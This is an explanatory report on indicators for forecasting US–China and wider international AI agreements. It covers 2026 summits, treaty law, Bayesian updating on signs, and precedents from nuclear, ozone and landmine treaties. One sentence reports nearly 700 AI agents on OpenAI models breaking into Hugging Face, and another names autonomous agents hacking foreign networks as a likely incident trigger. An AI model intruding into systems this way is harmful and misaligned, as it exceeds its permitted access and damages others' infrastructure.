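# Indicators and forecasting questions for tracking the prospects of international AI agreements

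## What an international AI agreement could be, and where things stood in late 2026

An international AI agreement is an arrangement in which two or more states accept common rules or procedures for developing or using AI. Proposals range from an emergency hotline between governments to a worldwide halt on building more powerful systems. The United States and China lead in AI, so most forecasts depend on what their governments will accept. In 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI risks and to set up a channel for warning each other of incidents, but neither accepted any limit on what its companies may build. Observers disagree about where this will lead, partly because they use "treaty" to mean very different things.

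### How a treaty comes to bind

An *international AI regime* is a set of rules on AI that two or more states accept, with some way of administering them, such as a secretariat or regular meetings. It may be binding or non-binding. A *binding agreement* creates duties under international law. A declaration or a dialogue does not, so a government can abandon one without violating international law.

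Binding agreements usually pass through several stages, which can be years apart. Negotiators first settle a text. Many forums use a *consensus rule*, under which any participating state can block a text by formally objecting. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons work this way. *Signature* signals that a government intends to join. A signatory must not defeat the treaty's purpose, but it does not yet have to carry out the terms. *Ratification* is the formal act by which a state accepts those terms as law. In the United States this normally takes a two-thirds vote in the Senate, though presidents also conclude binding executive agreements without one. The duties begin when the treaty *enters into force*, usually after a number of ratifications fixed in the text. The Council of Europe's AI convention, open for signature since September 2024, requires five.

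States can also leave a treaty. The default rules are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A party may withdraw as the treaty provides or with the consent of every other party. If the treaty has no withdrawal provision, a party has no right to leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. An unforeseen change of circumstances is grounds for leaving only if the original circumstances were an essential basis of the state's consent and the change radically transforms its remaining obligations. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that for AI, such a change might be a state outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced systems than the members have.

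### Five things that people call an AI treaty

An incident hotline is the least demanding kind of agreement. Each government agrees to warn the other when an AI system does something dangerous across a border, and developers remain free to train whatever they like. Shared testing standards require more, because governments would have to agree on which tests a model must pass before release and then trust each other's results. A ban on particular uses, such as letting software decide on a nuclear strike, restricts what armies or firms can do in one activity without restricting the underlying technology.

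Limits on training would restrict the technology itself, usually through a ceiling on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Finke takes such a ceiling from a draft agreement by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and assumes that the NATO states and China sign. Better data and algorithms would still improve models below the ceiling. Finke also assumes that no signatory can switch off another's data centres, so the main penalty for cheating would be loss of reputation.

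The paper is mostly about how such limits would end. None of the arms control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed names conditions under which the whole treaty lapses. They mainly set rules for a state that wants to withdraw before the treaty has reached its goal. For AI, Finke wants conditions for raising the ceiling that track the real risk, that everyone can verify, that leave states room to change their minds, and that have worked before. These aims conflict. A fixed expiry date is trivial to verify but is unrelated to whether AI has become safe. Progress in safety research is more closely related to the risk, but nobody has settled how to judge when there is enough of it. None of the seven kinds of condition that Finke grades scores high on both accuracy and verifiability.

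Finke therefore recommends postponing the decision. The limits would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they would either extend the limits by two years or let the agreement end. A state could leave earlier over extraordinary events by giving four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. The grades are one author's judgement, and the scheme makes the large assumption that the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. President Donald Trump has called the technology "almost completely good", according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, a report by the American broadcaster Voice of America.

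The most far-reaching agreement would be a full moratorium, in which several states stop a defined kind of training or deployment, with a stated scope and some enforcement. A temporary stop by one company or one state is a pause, which is a separate event with a different probability. In November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called on lawmakers to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and to ban superintelligence. She was asking for American legislation, which would not by itself have produced an international agreement.

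The probability of one of these outcomes is a poor guide to the probability of the others. Suppose a forecaster gives a working US–China hotline by the end of 2027 an 80% chance (the figure is invented). If she also believes that no training limit could come before a hotline, she can conclude only that the chance of a training limit by that date is at most 80%, so it could be 60% or 1%. That belief may also be wrong, since governments might go straight to limits after a catastrophe. A hotline might also make limits less likely, by persuading both governments that they have done enough. And the country that is ahead would give up almost nothing by agreeing to a hotline, but would risk its lead by agreeing to a training limit.

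### The United States and China, May to December 2026

In mid-May Trump went to Beijing, where he and President Xi Jinping agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising". But the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, concluded in *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) that the summit had brought few major new deals and left strategic competition unchanged. Officials of the two countries had already met for an AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, as the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported in *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*, and no binding agreement followed.

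China's commerce ministry said that China and the United States held their first AI dialogue during September's trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). UDN's Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* says that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it. However, Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that the US administration described upcoming talks in November as the inaugural ones. A forecasting question about "the first round" would therefore already have resolved yes by China's count, but would still have been open by the US administration's.

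Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September, and the governments announced the results the next day. The brief notice in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with its next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House name for the talks was "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported; Trump dislikes the word "artificial". Beijing's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", a line that appears in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

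Trump made the deal's limits clear when he told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more, while Finke works with a lead of about seven months. A president who believes the larger figure will think he has more to lose from a ceiling than one who believes the smaller.

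The incident channel existed mainly as an intention. The White House gave no opening date and did not say which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share, as InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system that makes large AI companies report serious incidents to it. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and they would probably need technical staff for the job. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent breaking into websites or networks in the other country. Nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models had already broken into the AI platform Hugging Face that summer.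 Each of the steps Triolo listed would leave some trace, so a forecaster can track them separately rather than rely on the announcement of a channel.

On 10 November, in a speech for the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York, Bessent said Washington expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Either side could also promptly alert the other to a serious incident. He cautioned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. Exchanging practices is well short of adopting a common standard. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

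The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, then announced the chip rule in a release dated 15 November and filed it on the 16th. The rule covers remote access, which generally means renting the computing power of chips in somebody else's data centre (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Earlier rules restricted sales of certain advanced chips to Chinese companies, but it was less clear whether those companies could rent the same chips in a third country.

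Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give companies from China or other listed states access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Under US export law, that score depends on a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it handles. The threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to TechCrunch, as cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The licence requirement can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their use changes, and BIS expects exporters to keep records of how data centres check their customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, with an exception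 for qualifying American companies.

BIS (2026) said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury, which also led the AI talks for Washington, and the National Security Council. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives its effective date as 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures that week, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The rule keeps computing power away from Chinese companies, and Beijing has no part in running it. It therefore does not count as progress towards an international limit on compute, although it involves the sort of records an inspector of a training ceiling would want, showing who uses which data centre.

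The American and Chinese accounts of what the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen differ. Bessent told CNBC the next day that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's name for AI. He also said in the interview, covered in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Read literally, the first statement covers every choice of target, while the second might cover only the order to begin an operation. In the Chinese account in Global Times (2026), Xi urged both countries to guard against safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", but the account says nothing specific about armed forces. VOA reported that no written statement after the talks included the military understanding.

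Xi and Joe Biden set a precedent in November 2024 when they agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts. Bessent's version covers far more military activity and has no published text behind it. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the practical question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Trump's own remarks do little to clarify this. After the summit he told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*), but VOA also quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation".

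Two meetings were still due in 2026. UDN gave 27 November as the date of the next round of the dialogue, but forecasters should not count that round as held until a readout from either capital confirms it. The G20 leaders' summit in Miami was due on 14 and 15 December, and Trump said that Xi would come, according to the Russian report AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The summit seemed unlikely to produce much on AI rules. In July, Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Washington had removed much of the agenda's substance. Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026) lists the main themes as deregulation, energy security and new technologies.

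### What the two governments did not agree

In these announcements, neither government accepted a binding duty on AI, and they included no limit on training, no common test that a model must pass before release, and no inspection of each other's developers. The governments still had not published a threshold for using the incident channel. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted at the end of November that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work in practice. The two governments also had not settled who else should join the talks. Beijing wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, but the dialogue includes only China and the United States.

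People disagree about whether this record points to further agreement. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, saw September's working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms as an effort to make stability between the two countries last, and Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. On this view, officials who have learned to report accidents to each other are better placed to negotiate limits. Others are more doubtful. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship can support, and Zhu Feng of Nanjing University warned after Shenzhen against "excessive illusions" about summits. A harsher view is that the talks substitute for action, because they let both leaders claim to be managing the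 danger while the race goes on. A dialogue, a promised hotline and three friendly summits are about what a forecaster would expect to see whichever view is right, so they are weak evidence for any of them.

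## What makes a sign a leading indicator

An *indicator* of an international AI agreement is an observable fact that is more likely, or less likely, if the world is heading for an agreement than if it is not. By that standard, the US–China summits of 2026 were poor indicators. Economists have searched for reliable signs of recession since the 1930s, and American intelligence analysts have searched for reliable signs of war since the 1940s. Both ran into problems that forecasters of AI treaties will also face.

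### Leading, coincident and lagging signs

A *leading indicator* appears early enough before the outcome to change a forecast. A *coincident indicator* appears at about the same time, and a *lagging indicator* appears only once the outcome is under way or settled. The Conference Board, an American business research group, publishes an index of each kind for the US economy. Its leading index combines ten series, including building permits, stock prices and weekly hours in manufacturing, and turns about seven months before the economy does, according to the Conference Board's *About the Leading Economic Index and the Coincident Economic Index* (2024). The coincident index includes payrolls and industrial production.

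Even among statistics that economists had chosen for their relevance to the business cycle, only a minority were leading indicators. According to *Indicators of Business Expansions and Contractions*, the US Census Bureau's monthly report in the 1960s tracked 80 American series. Of these, 30 led the business cycle, 15 roughly coincided with it, 7 lagged it, and the other 28 had none of these labels.

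Intelligence lists began less formally, after the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948, when small groups of American analysts started writing down the kinds of activity that might precede an attack. This history comes from *Warning Intelligence*, a 1987 monograph by Grabo, who had spent 30 years as a warning analyst for the Defense Department. An item on the list was an indicator, and evidence that it was happening was an indication. Grabo thought the word "indication" suited the work because it means only a symptom or a suggestion.

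Whether a sign leads or lags depends on the outcome being forecast. If the question is whether the United States and China will agree to limit training compute, money in a national budget for inspecting data centres might be a leading indicator, and the signing ceremony would be a coincident one. But if the question is when the limit will enter into force, the ceremony is a leading indicator, possibly preceding the outcome by several years.

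### Causes and preconditions

An indicator need not cause the outcome it predicts, so bringing about the indicator may not change the chance of the outcome. For example, a government might recruit data-centre inspectors because it expects to sign a treaty. The recruitment is a good indicator, but a campaigner who persuaded the government to hire a few more inspectors would do little to make the treaty more likely.

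Economists use indicators without agreeing on what causes recessions. Zarnowitz (1992), in *Composite Indexes of Leading, Coincident, and Lagging Indicators*, argued that no single proven cause explains all business cycles and that no single chain of symptoms always precedes a downturn, which is a reason to combine many series in one index. Still, an indicator is hard to trust if nobody can explain why it works. Moore and Shiskin (1967), in *An Explicit Scoring System for Business Cycle Indicators*, reviewed 122 series and refused to give great weight to any of them, however good its record, unless it measured something with a key role in the cycle. They wanted some assurance that the series would keep behaving as it had. AI treaties have hardly any track record, so the choice of indicators has to depend more on explaining why a sign should precede an agreement.

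A *precondition* is something that must be in place before the outcome can happen, but its presence may be only weak evidence that the outcome will happen. The American and Chinese governments must be on speaking terms to sign a treaty, but they are also on speaking terms in most years when they sign nothing. *Combating Surprise*, an article published by the CIA, proposes forecasting from a pathway of steps or conditions that lead to an event. A pathway helps forecasters notice what is still missing, but governments tend to take the easy steps first, so a pathway that is four-fifths complete may stay that way for decades.

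### How far one sign should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

*odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio*

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the sign if an agreement is coming, divided by its probability if none is coming.

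The numbers in this example are illustrative. A forecaster starts with a 15% chance of an agreement, so her odds are 0.15 / 0.85, or about 0.18. She thinks a summit declaration on AI has a probability of 0.8 if an agreement is coming and 0.5 if it is not, because leaders issue declarations for many reasons. The likelihood ratio is 1.6, so if the declaration appears, her odds rise to about 0.28, a probability of 22%. She also watches for a rarer sign, which is each government naming inspectors with legal power to enter data centres. She gives this a probability of 0.3 if an agreement is coming and 0.03 if it is not, so its likelihood ratio is 10.

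| Sign | Probability if an agreement is coming | Probability if none is coming | Estimate if the sign appears | Estimate if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declaration | 0.8 | 0.5 | 22% | 7% |
| Inspectors named | 0.3 | 0.03 | 64% | 11% |

The last column uses the probabilities of *not* seeing the sign. For the inspectors these are 0.7 and 0.97, a ratio of about 0.72. Their absence lowers the estimate only from 15% to 11%, because most treaties in her imagined world come without this sign. For the declaration, the ratio for absence is 0.4, so a summit that ends with no declaration is somewhat more informative than one that ends with the usual declaration.

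She puts the chance of ever seeing the inspectors at only 7%, against 55% for the declaration, and anyone deciding what to watch has to take that into account. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) uses a measure called "value of information", which weights the size of an update by how likely the forecaster thinks it is. In the example, the average move is about 8 percentage points for the declaration and 7 for the inspectors, so the two are nearly level on that simple measure. A measure that gives extra weight to large moves would put the inspectors well ahead.

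McCaslin and her colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 people and turned their answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how much the answers would change their view of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Eight people is a very small sample, and the outcome was extinction, not a treaty. But McCaslin and colleagues' explanation plausibly applies to treaties too. They suggest that popular questions are often about events that matter in themselves but may reveal little about anything else. Whether Trump and Xi will meet again could well be such a question.

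### Four tests for a candidate sign

The first consideration is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the sign if an agreement is coming divided by its probability if none is. People neglect the second probability, because it is easy to explain how a coming treaty would produce the sign and stop there. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) sketched three scenarios for 2025 and listed predictors for each. Rising US–China tension was a predictor of two of them, one with a booming AI industry at odds with the Pentagon and one with a declining industry that depended on defence money. Evidence of tension therefore counted against the third scenario, in which relations improved, but could not distinguish between the other two. Commercial investment in AI research could distinguish between them. A likelihood ratio always compares particular outcomes, so the same sign can have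 a ratio of 10 for one pair of outcomes and 1 for another.

The ratio is also very sensitive to small probabilities that nobody can measure. If the chance of naming inspectors without a treaty in prospect is 0.1 instead of 0.03, seeing them named raises the 15% estimate to 35%, not 64%. Moore and Shiskin admitted to a similar weakness in their method, which scored each series out of 100 on six criteria. They conceded that explicit scores may only move the analyst's judgement to an earlier stage, but still thought scoring worthwhile because it let others see the judgements and dispute them.

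A useful sign must also come early enough. Intelligence analysts separate strategic warning, which comes while leaders can still take countermeasures, from tactical warning, which comes when the attacking forces are already moving or cannot be called back. Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns, who drew up a list of business indicators in 1938, described an ideal indicator that would precede every recovery by the same interval, preferably six months, for half a century or more. Actual lead times are estimated from much less evidence. Moore and Shiskin found that unemployment among married men began to rise an average of 15 months before a business peak, but they had data for only two peaks, with leads of 19 and 11 months. Series with longer histories suggested that the typical lead was closer to four months. Lead times estimated from a handful of old arms treaties are unreliable for the same reason.

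Publication delays shorten the warning a sign gives, and how much the sign should change a forecast also depends on the question's deadline. If governments usually named inspectors three years before a treaty, the naming of inspectors should barely raise the estimated chance of a treaty within twelve months, even if it greatly raised the estimate for the next five years.

Someone may also be staging the sign. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The popular version, *Goodhart's law*, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes four ways this happens, and the most relevant to diplomacy is the adversarial one, in which people game the measure. For example, governments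 with no intention of agreeing on anything might learn that a summit declaration quiets their critics, and start issuing declarations as often as governments that mean it. The probability of a declaration would then be 0.8 whether or not a government meant it, so a declaration would provide no evidence.

A declaration can even be evidence against an agreement. If governments issue declarations mainly to put off demands for real limits, a declaration might have a probability of 0.9 when no agreement is coming and 0.8 when one is. Seeing one should then lower the estimated probability of an agreement from 15% to about 14%. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, draw a similar distinction in a mathematical setting between a weak version of the law, under which pushing a measure too far is useless for the real goal, and a strong version, under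 which it is harmful.

Signs that are disruptive or politically difficult to produce are harder to fake. Grabo pointed out that political deception is easier than military deception, and that offering to negotiate on the eve of an attack is a simple ruse that can work. Governments do not normally make huge, disruptive military preparations during a crisis unless they mean to use force or expect to need it. For AI, the nearest equivalent might be a law that forces a country's own developers to open their records to inspectors, since powerful companies would fight it. A government might still pass such a law for purely domestic reasons, so the law could appear even if no treaty followed.

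Finally, an outsider must be able to observe the sign, preferably on a date known in advance. The most informative facts about a negotiation, such as each delegation's instructions, are usually secret. A known date matters because a forecaster can count a sign as absent only if she knows when it was due. For example, a round of US–China talks was due on 27 November 2026. People who believe a rumour of secret talks never have to lower their estimates, because the rumour sets no date. Keeping a copy of what was visible at the time also helps. *Leading Economic Index for the US Rose for the Second Consecutive Month* (2026) explains that the Conference Board recomputes the whole history of its indexes once a year. As a result, an old signal may look clearer on a new chart than it did to the people who had to act on it.

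### One summit counted three times

After the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Bessent gave a television interview, Trump spoke to Fox News, and Chinese state media published their own account. A forecaster could treat these as three signs, each with the declaration's ratio of 1.6. Multiplying the three ratios gives about 4.1, which would raise her forecast from 15% to 42%.

That is a mistake, because all three statements came from one meeting. Once the presidents had met, officials and state media were almost certain to talk about it, whether or not an agreement was coming. The second and third statements therefore have ratios close to 1, and the estimate should stay near 22%. Grabo calls the equivalent error in intelligence work *false confirmation*, in which information from a single origin reaches the analyst through apparently independent sources.

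A forecaster can avoid double counting by calculating each new likelihood ratio on the assumption that the earlier signs have already appeared. Suppose the second statement comes from the other capital and contains a new detail. Given the first statement, that detail has a probability of 0.6 if an agreement is coming and 0.5 if none is. The ratio is 1.2, which raises the estimate from 22% to 25%. The same method applies to signs from different events with a shared cause. A thaw in trade relations might produce a summit, a dialogue and an incident channel within a few months, and a forecaster who gives each its full value would count the thaw three times.

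### How the older fields handled false alarms

An indicator's false-alarm rate depends on what counts as one signal, so forecasters have to define the signal before counting. For example, investors watch the yield curve, which inverts when long-term government bonds pay less than short-term ones. The CFA Institute (2023) counted 76 inversions in the United States since February 1977 and only six recessions. Yet NBC Los Angeles said that a recession was overdue after the inversion that began in 2022, and that the signal had been wrong only once before, in the mid-1960s. The first count includes inversions that lasted a single day, while the second evidently treats a long spell as one signal. Someone counting "summit statements that mention AI" could also get almost any false-alarm rate by changing the definition.

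The Conference Board tries to filter out false alarms with a rule it calls the three Ds, for duration, depth and diffusion. The rule signals a recession only when the leading index has fallen far enough over six months and the weakness has spread across its components. Even with this rule, the Board wrongly warned every month from July 2022 until February 2024 that a recession was coming, while output, jobs and consumer spending grew faster than their trend (Dan Burns, *Leading Economic Index no longer signals US recession*, Reuters, 2024).

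The rule gave the signal again in August 2025, but this time the Board said that it was not forecasting a recession, according to the Conference Board's *Leading Economic Index for the US Declines in August* (2025). In November 2026 it still expected the expansion to continue, with growth of 2.3% for the year, according to Boursorama's *USA : les indicateurs avancés du Conference Board en repli en octobre* (2026). The Board still published the signal but no longer let it determine the forecast. That seems a reasonable response to the rule's poor recent record, though it leaves more to the economists' discretion.

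Intelligence analysts worry about how false alarms affect the people who hear them. Early in the Second World War, Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe, often at the last minute. Grabo notes that informants' warnings of those attacks were valid when given. But by the time the attack came on 10 May 1940, the French and the Dutch had stopped believing such warnings, and they failed to alert their forces. A tally of hits and misses would have counted the earlier warnings as failures. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) challenges the habit of sorting warnings into successes and failures. Similarly, if AI talks collapse in November and resume in March, the signs that pointed to the talks were not necessarily false. But anyone whose forecast fails can claim that the event is merely late. A forecaster can guard against this by writing down beforehand how much delay she will allow.

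### Signs that point both ways

Some signs make a weak agreement more likely and a strong one less likely. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance of no agreement by some date, a 30% chance of a weak one such as a hotline, and a 10% chance of a limit on training. The two governments then announce that their talks will cover only incident reporting. She gives this announcement a probability of 0.3 if no agreement is coming, 0.6 if a weak one is, and 0.2 if a training limit is. After the announcement, her chance of some agreement rises from 40% to 53%, while her chance of a training limit falls from 10% to 5%.

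The result depends on her belief that governments planning a training limit would rarely narrow their talks like this. Someone who thinks hotlines build the trust needed for limits might put that probability at 0.6 instead of 0.2. The same announcement would then raise their estimate of the chance of a training limit from 10% to 14%.

Advocates and sceptics of AI treaties often disagree in this way because they hold different models of how states behave. If Chinese developers drew level with American ones, an advocate might give the news a ratio of 2, believing that governments accept limits once neither expects to win the race. A sceptic might give it a ratio of 0.5, believing that a close race makes each government more afraid of falling behind. If both started at 15%, the advocate would rise to 26% and the sceptic would fall to 8%. Both would have done the arithmetic correctly, and more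 news of the same kind would push them further apart. A third person who finds the two models equally plausible should not change her estimate, because for her the two effects cancel out.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, found a milder form of this disagreement between people who were worried about AI and people who were not. The two groups would change their minds over largely different events. The worried group's most informative questions tended to concern alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, while the sceptics' tended to concern lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful AI. On treaties, the two camps could make progress by testing their models of state behaviour against evidence, such as how rival states behaved in the past when one caught up with the other. They could also look for signs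 that both would interpret the same way. For example, if Beijing and Washington let each other's inspectors into their largest data centres, it is hard to think of a model of state behaviour on which a training limit would become less likely.

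## What came before earlier arms control and environmental treaties

Rival governments have negotiated over dangerous technologies since 1946, so possible signs of a coming agreement can be checked against the historical record. Four efforts that ended in a treaty, on nuclear testing, nuclear proliferation, ozone and landmines, show how early each sign appeared. The failed efforts matter as much, because several began with the same signs. Lead times here are measured to the treaty's signature, not its entry into force.

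### Nuclear testing, 1958 to 1963

At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting nuclear tests. That summer an international conference of experts in Geneva studied how outsiders could detect a test. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), which draws on declassified American documents, recounts their conclusion that 170 control posts would detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after the experts finished, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. A three-power moratorium began that autumn.

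The treaty came almost five years after the pause in testing began in 1958, and it was narrower than the ban on all tests that the three powers had set out to negotiate. By the spring of 1960 they had only two large questions left to settle, the number of inspections and the length of a moratorium on small underground tests. Then, in May, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which ended the chance of a deal at that month's Paris summit. Moscow resumed testing in September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, and the two superpowers exploded more than 200 weapons between them in 1961 and 1962. Anyone who had taken the 1958 pause as a sign of a coming treaty would have dismissed it when testing resumed, 23 months before the treaty was signed.

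The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the usual example of a scare that produces an agreement, and the timing of the hotline agreement fits. The American and Soviet governments had both proposed a direct link earlier in 1962, but only as part of their plans for general disarmament. In a December paper, the United States proposed agreeing on the link separately, and the two governments signed on 20 June 1963, according to FAS's *Hot Line Agreements*.

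The Cuban missile crisis is less directly linked to the test ban. Burr and Montford think it increased both sides' interest in a ban, but negotiators then failed again over inspections, and Khrushchev rejected a limited ban until late spring. On 2 July 1963 he accepted a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which avoided the question of inspections, according to the Arms Control Association. The three powers signed five weeks later. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, the political scientist Weisiger also doubts that the Cold War's technical near-misses made governments much more open to arms control.

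The hotline was almost useless as a warning of the treaty, because it came less than seven weeks earlier and Kennedy had announced the decisive Moscow talks ten days before the hotline was signed. The technical talks were a better guide to the treaty's content than to its date. The experts had been most certain about explosions in the atmosphere, and the treaty banned those but not underground tests. Underground testing then became routine, which Burr and Montford say made it easier for the superpowers to keep developing weapons.

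### From the Irish resolution to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1958, Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, first asked the United Nations to act against the spread of nuclear weapons. On 4 December 1961, the General Assembly adopted his call for an international agreement without objection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature six years and seven months later, on 1 July 1968.

The unanimous support for the Irish resolution was partly staged. In a confidential report, *Irish Resolution on Preventing the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, the Irish delegate Ronan (1961) explains that France would have abstained in a vote, so the Irish arranged for the committee to approve the text by acclamation. France did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, so its intention to abstain was more informative than the committee's unanimous approval.

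The Irish also worded the resolution to avoid the main dispute, over NATO's plans to share American nuclear weapons with allies. The historian Mervyn O'Driscoll, in the Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor*, traces the opening in 1961 to Kennedy replacing Eisenhower as president, which made Washington willing to overrule its reluctant allies. A clearer vote came on 12 June 1968, 19 days before signature, when the Assembly endorsed the finished treaty by 95 to 4, with 21 abstentions (UN General Assembly's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968)).

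### Ozone, 1974 to 1987

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone layer. American agencies banned most CFC sprays in March 1978, which cut the country's CFC consumption by nearly half, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 1993). Sweden was about to start its own ban, and governments had held a first international meeting on controls in 1977 and planned a second in Bonn in December 1978 (EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978)). The Montreal Protocol, which limits CFCs, came in 1987, nine years after the American ban, so a forecaster who took these early steps as signs of a treaty within five years would have been wrong.

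The American ban may nonetheless have helped bring about the treaty. European governments let their companies keep selling CFCs for sprays, and *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) gives an estimate that American producers lost 20% of the world market. The ban also left those producers with too much capacity and little power to raise prices. By the mid-1980s, limits on CFCs would have hurt DuPont, the world's largest producer, less than in 1974, and it had more to gain from limits that also applied to European producers.

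DuPont had promised in the 1970s to stop making CFCs if credible research showed them to be a serious danger. It then led industry opposition to further controls until the mid-1980s, according to Smith (1998). But on 26 September 1986 it called for a protocol to limit emissions worldwide, though it still saw no immediate hazard at current levels. Formal negotiations opened that December, and the Montreal Protocol followed on 16 September 1987, just under a year after DuPont's statement.

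Executives said they had followed the science, and DuPont's own scientists had concluded in 1986 that growing CFC production would deplete ozone. Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on money. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, but customers would buy them only if governments restricted CFCs. Its managers also expected strict American rules if the industry did nothing. The company announced a complete phase-out only in March 1988, six months after the treaty, so the leading indicator was its more cautious statement of 1986.

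Governments adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985. It was a *framework convention*, which commits states to cooperate on a problem and leaves the limits to later protocols. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole two months later. The two events came 30 and 28 months before the Montreal Protocol, so they are hard to separate as indicators.

Even a forecaster with all these signs could not have been sure of the American position in the spring of 1987. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and his allies were still questioning the science. In May the president's economic advisers estimated that the benefits of a freeze and a 20% cut were about 100 times the costs. Reagan sided with the treaty's supporters in late June, twelve weeks before its adoption, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024). His decision was the most informative sign, but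 his staff kept it quiet.

### Landmines, 1995 to 1997

Belgium passed the first national law against anti-personnel mines in March 1995, and Canada announced a moratorium in January 1996 (The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Anti-Personnel Mines around the World*). These steps came 33 and 23 months before the Mine Ban Treaty. The official negotiations, which required consensus, ended on 3 May 1996 with only modest changes to the existing rules and no ban.

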